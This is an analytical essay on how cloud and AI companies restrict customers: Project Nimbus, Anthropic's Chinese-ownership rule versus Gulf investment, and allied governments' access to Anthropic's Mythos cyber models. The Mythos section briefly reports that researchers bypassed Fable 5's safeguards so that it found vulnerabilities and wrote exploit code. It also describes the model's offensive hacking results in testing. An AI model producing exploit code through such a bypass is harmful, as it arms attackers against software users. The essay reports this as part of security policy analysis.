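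Google said it was "false" to imply that the company had been involved in illegal activity and "categorically wrong" to suggest that it would evade its legal obligations. Amazon said it had no processes for circumventing confidentiality obligations. Neither company answered when asked whether it had ever used the payments. Israel's Finance Ministry called the suggestion that it makes companies break the law "baseless" but would not disclose the terms. On the ban on restricting service, Google declined to say which of Israel's demands it had accepted.

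### Which policy applies to Nimbus

Google has said for years that its ordinary rules apply to Nimbus. In 2024 its spokespeople repeatedly said that the Israeli ministries using it had agreed to follow Google's public terms of service and acceptable use policy. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, told employees the same that October. Google also says the contract is "not directed at" highly sensitive, classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence.

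The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) quotes an overview of the contract from the Israeli government's procurement website. According to this overview, Israel adjusted the suppliers' service agreements, and only the adjusted version governs the cloud services. The adjusted terms are confidential. In an email written before the bid, a Google lawyer warned that the company would have to accept a "non negotiable contract" and that Israel could impose changes unilaterally. In 2021, an Israeli Finance Ministry lawyer told reporters that the tender requirements did not allow the suppliers to end the service.

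Google's statement might still be accurate in a narrow sense. Internal reports obtained by The Intercept (2025) indicate that Israel agreed to follow Google's acceptable use policy. But Google saw a "relatively low risk" of a violation because it understood the policy as banning things like computer viruses and sexual images, which a government was unlikely to post. According to the reports, the interpretation most favourable to Israel also prevails wherever Google's terms conflict with Israel's requirements. The policy could therefore apply without giving Google any practical way to stop surveillance.

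The claim that the contract is "not directed at" military or intelligence work is also ambiguous, because the contract could still allow such work. According to the internal reports, unclassified work was expected from both the Defence Ministry and Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, while classified work would go into a separate contract. Under the terms in the published overview, the government can use any service in the suppliers' catalogue. Israel also requires its leading arms makers to buy from Google and Amazon. When asked about this, a Google spokesperson said that the company would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel's leading arms makers required to use Google, Amazon cloud services*. Even if Google kept that promise, the customer could build such a system itself with Google's tools.

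Google understood these risks before it signed. Its report warned that Israel might use the cloud to facilitate human rights violations in the West Bank, and that Google would have "very limited visibility" into what the customer was doing. Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy Google hired to assess the deal, recommended withholding AI and machine learning from the Israeli military. The Intercept found in 2022 that Google had made its full set of AI tools available to Israeli government customers, including the Defence Ministry. When Google signed the deal, its AI Principles ruled out surveillance that violated international norms. The deal took away much of its power to keep that pledge in Israel, almost four years before Google deleted the pledge altogether.

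Amazon has made fewer public claims about Nimbus, so there are fewer to contradict. Its acceptable use policy also forbids customers from violating other people's legal rights. A spokesperson told the Guardian that Amazon respects customers' privacy and does not "have visibility into their workloads".

### What a cloud supplier can see and stop

Cloud suppliers usually know how much storage a customer uses, where the data is, which services the customer runs and what it pays, but they often cannot or will not look at the data itself. This restraint is valuable because hospitals, newspapers and foreign governments could hardly use Azure if Microsoft read their files whenever it suspected misuse. A supplier that inspected everything would also become a surveillance risk itself. A company that develops AI models but sells them through someone else's cloud may see even less. IHRB's *Business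 responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* points out that Palantir and Microsoft both use some of Anthropic's technology, which connects Anthropic to conflicts where it may not deal with the army directly.

A supplier that does not check how customers use its services depends on other people to discover violations. Microsoft acted against the Israeli ministry because intelligence officers and Microsoft employees talked to journalists. An agency with fewer leaks, or one in a country where reporters cannot work freely, could build the same kind of archive and keep its service. Even if Microsoft intends to treat every government alike, it may therefore enforce its rule mainly against those that journalists can investigate. It could reduce this bias by investigating unusual activity in its own records, such as a military customer's sudden need for thousands of terabytes of storage, without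 waiting for press reports.

Berger argues that companies have to act as a check on surveillance because courts and internal watchdogs tend to defer to security agencies, especially in wartime. But he asks whether Microsoft, if it objects to a surveillance programme itself and not just to hosting it, should also object to the agency using Word or Excel. He also worries that if suppliers often cut off security agencies, governments may stop relying on them, particularly on foreign ones. Israel dealt with this risk through the Nimbus contract, which removed the suppliers' power to cut it off. Google and Amazon reportedly won the contract over Microsoft partly because they accepted this term, so Microsoft may have lost business by keeping its right to enforce its rules.

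Even if better monitoring showed Google that Unit 8200 was storing the phone calls on its servers, the reported terms of its contract with Israel would forbid it to suspend the service. This would hold even if Google suspended other customers for the same thing. Google would have to persuade Israel to renegotiate, or break the contract and pay the penalties. According to Google's internal report, Israel can extend the contract to as long as 23 years.

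## Chinese-owned companies and Gulf states as customers

Google and Amazon reportedly gave up the power to cut off an existing customer in the Nimbus contract. Customer restrictions apply earlier, when a company decides who may buy at all. Anthropic has the strictest known customer restriction among the large American developers, since it refuses Chinese-controlled companies wherever they operate. But it also sells in the Gulf monarchies, which are not democracies either, and has taken money from their state investment funds. OpenAI and xAI have gone further and agreed to build data centres there.

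### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic already refused to serve customers in certain countries, including China, but companies from those countries signed up through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. On 4 September 2025, Anthropic announced in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* that it was barring organisations controlled from those countries through their ownership, "regardless of where they operate". This includes any entity more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. The ban also covers customers who use Claude through a cloud service, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*.

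Anthropic's main argument was that companies controlled from "authoritarian regions like China" can be legally compelled to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their employees would prefer. These companies might then use Claude to develop products that end up serving "adversarial military and intelligence services". Anthropic also feared that they would use distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one) to catch up, and then compete with "trusted technology companies" from the United States and allied countries. This last concern is partly commercial, though Anthropic presented it as a matter of national security.

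An Anthropic executive acknowledged that the rule would send some customers to competitors, and The Decoder puts the effect on global revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer quoted in Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, called the rule the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major US AI company.

Anthropic restated the rule in the policy that took effect on 12 November 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that a customer is now ineligible if it is incorporated or headquartered in an unsupported region, or if people or organisations there control it or own a majority of it. The 2025 announcement had mentioned only companies as majority owners, so the new wording makes it clearer that a firm owned by an individual in Shanghai is also barred. Anthropic calls the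 update a clarification. *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026), from the Russian business daily Kommersant, gives a further motive, saying that Anthropic is preparing for its stock market listing by removing revenue from customers who break the regional policy. That would explain why Anthropic is enforcing the rule more strictly now, but not why it has the rule.

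### A Singapore subsidiary with 60 or 45 per cent Chinese ownership

Suppose a company in Shenzhen owns 60 per cent of a software firm in Singapore, and a Singaporean fund owns the rest. Singapore is on Anthropic's list of supported countries, and the firm's staff and customers may all be there. Anthropic still bars the firm because its majority owner is in China. The bar applies whether or not the Shenzhen company interferes in the business, and whatever the firm wants to do with Claude.

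If the Shenzhen company owns 45 per cent, the majority test does not bar the firm, but the control test might. The firm is probably eligible if the Singaporean fund holds the other 55 per cent and appoints most of the board. It is probably barred if hundreds of small shareholders hold the 55 per cent, because the Shenzhen company may then be able to win every vote and choose the directors. It is probably also barred if a shareholder agreement lets the Shenzhen company appoint the chief executive. Anthropic did not define control in its 2025 announcement, so borderline cases depend on its judgment.

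Indirect ownership complicates the calculation. If the Shenzhen company owns 60 per cent of a Cayman Islands holding company, which owns 70 per cent of the Singapore firm, its economic share of the firm is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42 per cent. But the Shenzhen company holds a majority at each step, so it can decide what the firm does. A rule that only multiplied percentages would allow the firm to use Claude, although the control test should exclude it. A fifty-fifty joint venture also passes the majority test, because the threshold is more than 50 per cent, so its access also depends on who controls it.

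Anthropic can often find ownership percentages in company registers, but side agreements are harder to discover. In July 2026 it stepped up its detection efforts after reports that Ant Group and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, had accessed Claude through overseas entities and cloud services (Chang, 2026, *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*).

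Enforcement against individuals seems uneven. Since April, Anthropic has asked some users for a government ID and a selfie. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that several users said they lost their accounts after showing a Chinese passport, while others passed the check with one and kept their access. Anthropic's rule depends on where a person lives, not on nationality, so a Chinese citizen living in Singapore should be eligible. The users' statements do not establish where they lived, and Anthropic had published no figures on account closures by 12 November.

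### OpenAI's block and Microsoft's Chinese customers

OpenAI restricts access mainly by country. Its list of supported countries leaves out mainland China and Hong Kong, and in July 2024 the company began blocking users there from its API. Such a list does not by itself bar the Singapore firm in the example, even at 60 per cent Chinese ownership.

Microsoft kept selling OpenAI's models to Chinese customers after OpenAI blocked access from China. A spokesperson said eligible customers in China still had access "via models deployed in regions outside China", according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Won’t Follow OpenAI in Blocking China’s Access to AI Models*. Three customers of Azure's Chinese joint venture confirmed to The Information that they could use the models (Liu and Osawa, in *OpenAI’s China Ban Doesn’t Apply to Microsoft’s Azure China*). Microsoft also kept its service in Hong Kong, telling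 the local press that OpenAI, "as an independent company", makes its own decisions (South China Morning Post's *Microsoft maintains AI services in Hong Kong*). Some months later, it closed individuals' subscriptions in mainland China but kept those of businesses. Feng, in *Microsoft closes Azure subscription for individuals to access OpenAI in mainland China*, attributes this to local regulations, which would mean Microsoft was complying with China's rules rather than OpenAI's.

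ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has generally been Microsoft's biggest AI customer in recent years and was on track in June 2026 to spend more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's AI and cloud services. Ant Group, Meituan and Tencent also spend heavily on them. Ford and Hawkins report in *Microsoft makes big AI inroads in China by selling OpenAI models* that Microsoft can set its own policy on selling GPT models in China because of its unusual partnership with OpenAI. Microsoft does not sell Anthropic's models there. Its commercial chief told a sales meeting in July 2025 that Azure's AI revenue in China had roughly tripled in a year, growing faster than in any other territory.

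In November 2026 ByteDance was in advanced talks to spend about $500 million more on Azure, mostly for OpenAI's models, according to The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI*. Large Chinese companies can therefore still get OpenAI's models through Azure. OpenAI has complained to Microsoft in recent months that Chinese firms are distilling its models, according to *ByteDance nears $500m Azure deal for OpenAI models, The Information reports* (2026), but nobody has publicly accused ByteDance of doing so in this case.

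Microsoft sells AI models in China only to established companies, and it uses automated monitoring to stop customers from building competing products. But it does not watch Chinese customers more closely than others, and Ford and Hawkins point out that no supplier can completely prevent distillation. Under its agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft also keeps the models out of data centres in China for fear of theft, so customers there connect to servers in places such as Singapore. This protects the models' trained parameters from being copied, but it does not restrict what customers ask the models to do.

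There is an argument for Microsoft's approach. Much of the Chinese companies' spending supports their business outside China, and a company that uses GPT to answer shoppers' questions in Brazil poses no obvious threat. A rule based on use would allow that company and block one working for the Chinese army, whereas Anthropic's rule bars both. Anthropic would reply that a supplier cannot reliably tell the two apart. Unit 8200's archive on Azure gives that reply some support, since Microsoft says it did not know what the unit was storing.

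John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House of Representatives' committee on China, objects to the proposed deal because Microsoft also holds "crucial contracts with the Pentagon". The committee asked Microsoft for a briefing, and Moolenaar accused leading American companies of "playing both sides" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar*, 2026). Microsoft has applied one policy to ByteDance for years, so the charge of inconsistency better fits OpenAI, which refuses Chinese companies directly while its partner sells them the same models. OpenAI's defence is that Microsoft decides whether to sell to them. Ford and Hawkins found it unclear whether OpenAI had ever asked for a change of policy beyond its complaints about distillation.

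Google also limits developers' use of its Gemini models to a list of countries that excludes mainland China. xAI's acceptable use policy relies on export law, which restricts Chinese-owned customers less than Anthropic does. The law has so far allowed Microsoft to sell ordinary access to GPT models. Neither Google nor xAI is known to have an ownership test like Anthropic's.

### Gulf money and data centres

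All the large developers accept customers in the Gulf. OpenAI lists Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates among its supported countries, and Anthropic lists the same three and Oman.

OpenAI's Stargate UAE, announced in May 2025, is the most ambitious project. It is a one-gigawatt data centre complex in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. The Emirati company G42 is to build it, and OpenAI and the American software company Oracle are to operate it. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, chairs G42. In November 2025 xAI announced plans for a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia with Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. The two companies also plan to make xAI's Grok models available across the country.

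Gulf funds have invested in all three companies. MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology fund that Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs, bought into OpenAI in 2024. Later that year it invested in xAI alongside the sovereign wealth funds of Qatar and Oman. Anthropic named the Qatar Investment Authority among its investors on 2 September 2025, two days before it announced the ownership rule. MGX helped lead Anthropic's February 2026 funding round.

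Anthropic had been more reluctant before. CNBC reported in 2024 that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi investors on national security grounds when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its stake in the company. Dario Amodei explained the change in a memo to staff that WIRED obtained in July 2025. He estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and wrote that staying at the frontier of AI would be much harder without some of that money. He admitted that the investments would probably enrich dictators, which he disliked, but he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

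Amodei distinguished between taking money and handing over technology. He still opposed large data centres for training AI in the Gulf, because authoritarian governments that held part of the AI supply chain could use it to gain military dominance or leverage over democracies. A purely financial investor would get only a return. He expected accusations of hypocrisy and answered that a company can argue for a rule that binds everyone and still reluctantly follow its competitors if the rule fails and they go ahead.

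The distinction between an investor and a user is valid but limited. A shareholder with a few per cent of Anthropic gains no exemption from its usage policy and no right to see its models' parameters. The Gulf funds also do not control the company by the majority test that Anthropic applies to its customers. But Amodei acknowledged in the memo that investors can gain soft power by suggesting they might invest more in later rounds, though he intended to refuse any conditions they attached. Minority owners can also influence a customer, which is why Anthropic needs a control test for a firm with 45 per cent Chinese ownership.

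His argument about competitors is weaker, because it would also justify selling to Chinese companies. Microsoft sells to ByteDance, and Anthropic refuses to, even though competitors get the business. Anthropic must therefore think that giving Chinese companies access does more harm than taking Gulf money, and enough harm to justify refusing even if no other company does. That is a reasonable position, but it depends on the difference between access and investment, and it doesn't explain why Gulf governments may also have access.

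### The rules for Gulf governments

Gulf governments are subject to the same public usage policies as other customers. On paper, an Emirati ministry may not use Claude to track a dissident without consent or to identify posts to censor. It would need OpenAI's approval to use the company's models for any intelligence work, and OpenAI says it will not support mass domestic surveillance for any partner. OpenAI presented Stargate UAE as the first partnership in a programme to spread "democratic AI", which it said included safeguards against governments using AI to amass control.

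These limits matter in the UAE. Reuters reported in 2019 that the country had employed former American intelligence officers to hack the phones of activists and journalists. Yet no developer has published a contract with a Gulf government or a rule written specifically for one. Anthropic could relax its prohibitions for a Gulf agency through its government exception. A Gulf government would have a hard time reconciling surveillance of its own population with OpenAI's principles, but outsiders could not easily find out whether it had tried.

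In November 2025 the American government authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. Such requirements mainly reduce the risk that chips or technology will reach China, and do little to stop a government that obeys them from using AI against its own citizens.

### Which reason separates China from the Gulf

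Anthropic's announcement of the ownership rule cites authoritarianism, legal compulsion and rivalry with the United States without distinguishing between them. Only the rivalry clearly explains why Anthropic treats China and the Gulf states differently.

Anthropic refuses Chinese-owned companies but serves customers in the Gulf states, and authoritarianism does not explain the difference. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE are ruled by hereditary monarchs whom voters cannot remove, and Amodei used the word "dictators" when discussing their money. Anthropic also serves Turkmenistan, one of the most repressive states in the world. If Anthropic refused customers because they answered to an authoritarian government, its list of supported countries would be much shorter.

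The risk of legal compulsion is also a weak reason for treating Chinese-owned companies and Gulf states differently. Anthropic worries that a private company in Shenzhen might be forced to help the state's intelligence services. But the UAE's national security adviser chairs G42, so the state has little need of a law to obtain its cooperation. A firm wholly owned by Abu Dhabi's government is eligible for Claude, while a Singapore start-up with 60 per cent Chinese ownership is not, even if its only investor from China is a private toymaker. Anthropic could argue that Chinese law compels companies more broadly than Gulf law does, but it made no such comparison. It would also have to show that a Gulf ruler's informal power over state companies is less of a risk.

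Rivalry with the United States does distinguish China from the Gulf states. American forces have bases in Qatar and the UAE, and the US government treats the Gulf monarchies as security partners. This reason appears in Anthropic's text, where the company called China one of several "adversarial nations" and wrote that AI companies should ensure that the technology serves "US and allied strategic interests". Anthropic's fear of distillation also applies much more to China, because Chinese companies are the closest competitors of American developers and no Gulf company is comparably strong.

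The rule is therefore easier to defend as a restriction on America's rivals than as a restriction on authoritarian governments. A restriction based on rivalry follows American foreign policy and gives a Saudi or Emirati dissident no protection, whereas one based on authoritarianism would apply to any government that represses its people, including a friendly one. Anthropic also wrote that it wants AI to "advance democratic interests". It could apply that aim consistently by refusing to serve the security services of governments that no court or parliament can restrain, and by publishing the refusal. This policy would cover some governments that invest in Anthropic, but it would not require barring every company in the Gulf, since most have nothing to do with repression.

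The rivalry argument depends on Gulf partners keeping American technology away from China. G42 used to work with Chinese companies, including the telecoms manufacturer Huawei, but promised to cut those ties before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Microsoft and G42 also signed a binding agreement, developed with input from the American and Emirati governments, that gave both governments security assurances. If those assurances hold, a developer can consistently refuse ByteDance and work with G42. But OpenAI's agreements prohibit Microsoft from hosting GPT models in China because of the risk of theft, while OpenAI plans to run its own data centre in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI is therefore relying on G42 and the Emirati government to protect technology that it does not trust to Chinese facilities.

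## Allied governments' access to Anthropic's most capable models

Anthropic's ownership rule treats companies controlled from China and other unsupported countries differently from all others. Access also differed among US allies in 2026. Britain's government tested Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most powerful model, around the time of its announcement in April, while the EU's cybersecurity agency did not get access to a Mythos model until September. In June the US government barred all foreigners, including those from allied countries, from Anthropic's two newest models for 18 days.

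### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not release it to the public, because the model is exceptionally good at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), within a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Who gets the model first matters a great deal, because the same discovery can be used to repair software or break into it.

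The British government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, confirmed that the model improved on earlier ones. It succeeded in 73 per cent of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, about 20 hours' work for a human. Mythos Preview captured the whole network in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. But the network had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but left open whether it could break into well-defended ones.

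Anthropic shared the model with about 50 organisations for defensive work, in a programme called Project Glasswing. It named 11 launch partners, all American, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The rest were organisations that build or maintain critical software. Maintainers of open-source software could apply to join, but the announcement included no way for foreign governments to apply.

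On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing. They are based in more than 15 countries, and many work in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) comes closer to stating a criterion. For most partners, the company estimated that a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. This measure is based on the software's reach rather than its owner's nationality, but it favours suppliers with customers worldwide over, say, a small country's grid operator. It also does not cover which governments should have access.

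### Britain's head start on the EU

The UK's AI Security Institute had early access to Mythos Preview, according to *That Mythos moment* by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) that on 16 April Anthropic's head for the UK, Ireland and northern Europe said financial institutions in Britain would get the model within a week.

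No EU body had access at that point. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to get access. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. A European Commission spokesman said that once the Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act began in August, it would ensure access if needed. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI had meanwhile given the Commission access to a new model.

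Anthropic offered ENISA a place in Project Glasswing at the end of May, the first for an EU body, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a later Financial Times report that ENISA and NATO had received access. The report was premature about ENISA, which was still negotiating with Anthropic. One unresolved question was how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. The Commission confirmed only on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview.

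There are reasonable grounds for giving the British institute access first. It had run the same hacking tests on AI models since 2023, so it could measure how far Mythos Preview had advanced. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, published by Anthropic, also describes how the institute and its American counterpart had earlier tested the company's safeguards. A developer can sensibly give a new model to experienced testers before users. But the British banks were users too, and Anthropic declined to comment on ENISA's access. The EU's own concerns about terms may explain part of the delay.

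The delay mattered because Project Glasswing offers a temporary head start. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. ENISA spent more than three of those months negotiating, although it could use OpenAI's restricted cyber models in the meantime.

### Washington's say before the order

The US government tried to influence the list of partners well before it issued an order. At the end of April, the White House told Anthropic that it opposed adding about 70 companies to the original 50 (The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*), citing security and a shortage of computing power. Anthropic replied, "Compute is not a constraint," and said it was discussing additional parties with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic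 problem* (2026).

Five weeks later, after what it called "close collaboration" with the government and others, Anthropic added about twice as many organisations as the White House had objected to, so the White House did not have a lasting veto over the programme's size. It may still have influenced which organisations were admitted. Anthropic has not published the full list or said whether officials removed any organisations from it.

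### The export order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. The public version, Fable 5, has classifiers that pass risky requests, such as those about hacking, to a weaker model. Mythos 5, which lacks the cybersecurity safeguards, went to Project Glasswing's partners. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to expand access to Mythos 5 "in consultation with the US government".

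Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". This included the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the order (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). It was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. US export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, called a "deemed export". The order therefore cut off access for a Canadian programmer in Seattle but not for an American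 in Seoul.

The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Even a thorough check of individual accounts would not have been enough, because many businesses connect their own software to Claude, and that software sends requests on behalf of staff and customers whose passports Anthropic never sees.

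The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts made the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic repeated the work with other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the exploit code.

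Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If it is right, though, the government's reason for the suspension applied equally to models it left alone, including one in China that it could not control. Nationality was also a poor guide to the danger, since a method of bypassing safeguards works as well for a criminal in Ohio as for one abroad. The government could reply that it had to act quickly with the powers it had, and that foreign attackers are harder to prosecute. This might justify a brief suspension of Fable 5. Suspending Mythos 5 is harder to justify, because Anthropic had already vetted its users and deliberately given them a model without the safeguards in question.

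### What Anthropic offered and what the government kept

The Commerce Department eased the order first for Americans, letting Anthropic release Mythos 5 on 26 June to more than 100 US institutions, including government agencies, as Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign partners in Project Glasswing still had to wait for Mythos 5 while Anthropic "coordinate[d]" their access with the government, so ending the export controls did not restore equal access for allies and American organisations.

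Before the controls ended, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Its cost is that Fable 5 refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic also published a set of commitments to the government:

- Designated officials will get early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that they can test the models and their safeguards before broad release.
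- Anthropic will investigate significant bypasses and patterns of misuse quickly and notify the government, and will share its threat reports before publication.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic described its promises to the government as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, and did not say the government had demanded them in return for lifting the order. No allied state received a similar list.

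The Commerce Department can still withdraw access when it considers this appropriate, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. The government may not always need a formal order. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that OpenAI reportedly limited the release of GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request. Developers have good reason to agree to such requests after seeing a competitor lose its two best models on a Friday evening.

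### Allied reactions

Allied governments mostly responded by asking to be included in the system. The European Commission's spokesman looked forward to "intensifying" talks with Anthropic and noted that the EU had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help set controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed". Cohere, a Canadian AI company, expected governments to work with American technology where they could and build without it where they couldn't, which would benefit Cohere.

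Within a week of the order, more than 100 American and allied security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift it. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that leading figures called the order an own goal that weakened collective defence. The article predicts that Europe will gradually move its most sensitive security work to European systems while its businesses keep using American ones. It describes full technological independence as unachievable.

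### Access rules since the summer

Britain lost its privileged position on 1 September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the AI Security Institute. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reports that this was the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from pre-release tests of a model, and that similar American organisations did get access. British officials feared that American developers were becoming protectionist. Anthropic gave no reason, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. ENISA, which had just received Mythos 5, did not have the new version either (Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*).

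OpenAI also gives unrestricted access to its cyber models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). But it gave the EU access sooner than Anthropic did. ENISA had GPT-5.6-Cyber before it had Mythos 5, according to Newman's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (2026). ENISA also received GPT-6 Astra within about a week of that model's release on 3 September (The Next Web, *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*). The comparison with Astra is a little unfair to Anthropic, which never made Mythos 5 generally available. ENISA's access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, however, suggests that an American company could reach terms with the agency for a restricted model well before September.

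Anthropic has since widened access in two ways. In August it began to offer Mythos 5 inside security products that don't let customers prompt the model directly. A customer might receive a list of suggested repairs, for example, but cannot ask the model to write an exploit (Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026)). In October it opened its most capable models to applicants through three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the requirements for each tier.

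The lowest tier covers defensive work such as analysing malicious software, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. The middle tier covers authorised test attacks on an organisation's own systems. A government team can apply if it names its leader, shows evidence of its skills and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test. The requirements do not mention nationality. The highest tier covers tests of systems such as power grids and interbank payments, and includes the existing members of Project Glasswing. Anthropic reviews each application for this tier "in collaboration with the US government".

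An allied government can therefore now get a Mythos model by meeting requirements it can read in advance, which was impossible in April. For the most sensitive work, it must still pass a review in which another state takes part. A French agency that wanted to test France's power grid at this level would have to explain what it could not do in the middle tier, and might have to assume that American officials would read the explanation.

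### Who was responsible for each difference

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its capabilities, a reason that applied in every country. The company acted on this reason consistently, releasing Fable 5 to customers in general, at home and abroad, once it considered its safeguards strong enough.

Britain seems to have got access to Mythos Preview before the EU in the spring because Anthropic trusted the British institute, had worked with it and could agree terms quickly. The model's danger does not explain the order, because it was the same in London as in Athens, where ENISA has its headquarters. Trust can be a principled reason if a company states what earns it, such as secure systems or a record of competent testing, and lets all governments earn it the same way. Anthropic had not done this for government evaluators when it chose between them.

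The US government decided to exclude all foreigners between 12 and 30 June. Anthropic complied with the order but publicly objected to it, so those 18 days should not count against the company's consistency. Responsibility after that is much less clear. Anthropic has expanded Project Glasswing in coordination with the government, so outsiders cannot tell whether ENISA waited until September because of Anthropic, the Commission or Washington, or who decided that Britain should not test Mythos 5.1. This arrangement suits both Anthropic and the government, since neither has to defend a refusal that the other might have caused.

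### The objection that companies should not rank governments

Some critics would regard even a well-explained ranking as illegitimate. A company that shares a strategically important model with only some states has to judge which governments deserve it, and decide what to do when an ally becomes less democratic or when two rival authorities claim to govern the same country. Foreign ministries answer to parliaments for such judgments, but Anthropic's executives do not, and a government they refuse has nowhere to appeal.

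When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be best placed to run such work. In June it argued that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic's own decision that spring about which allied governments to give access would have failed the test of transparency, and probably that of clarity.

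The practical reply is that somebody had to choose who got access. Releasing Mythos Preview to everyone would have armed attackers, while withholding it from everyone would have left the flaws open until another developer's model found them. No international body could have picked 50 organisations within weeks. This is a good defence of a temporary arrangement and of choosing companies by the importance of their software, but it does not justify leaving governments to guess why they were refused.

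Letting the US government decide who gets access would solve only part of the problem. It is elected, but not by Europeans, and it gave less explanation for its June order than Anthropic had given for Project Glasswing. The German Marshall Fund article instead recommends a coalition of countries that control essential parts of the AI supply chain, such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which would agree on common standards for access. It argues that existing export control groups update their lists too slowly for AI because they have too many members and depend on consensus. A new coalition would have more legitimacy than a company or a single state, but the head start that access provides could easily be over before the coalition was set up.

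Anthropic already tells a private testing firm what evidence to submit, roughly how long a decision will take and when the firm may apply again. As a more modest step that it can take on its own, Anthropic could publish the same information for government institutes that want to test its models before release, and give its reasons when it turns an institute down.

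## Meta's Llama and Chinese military use of American models

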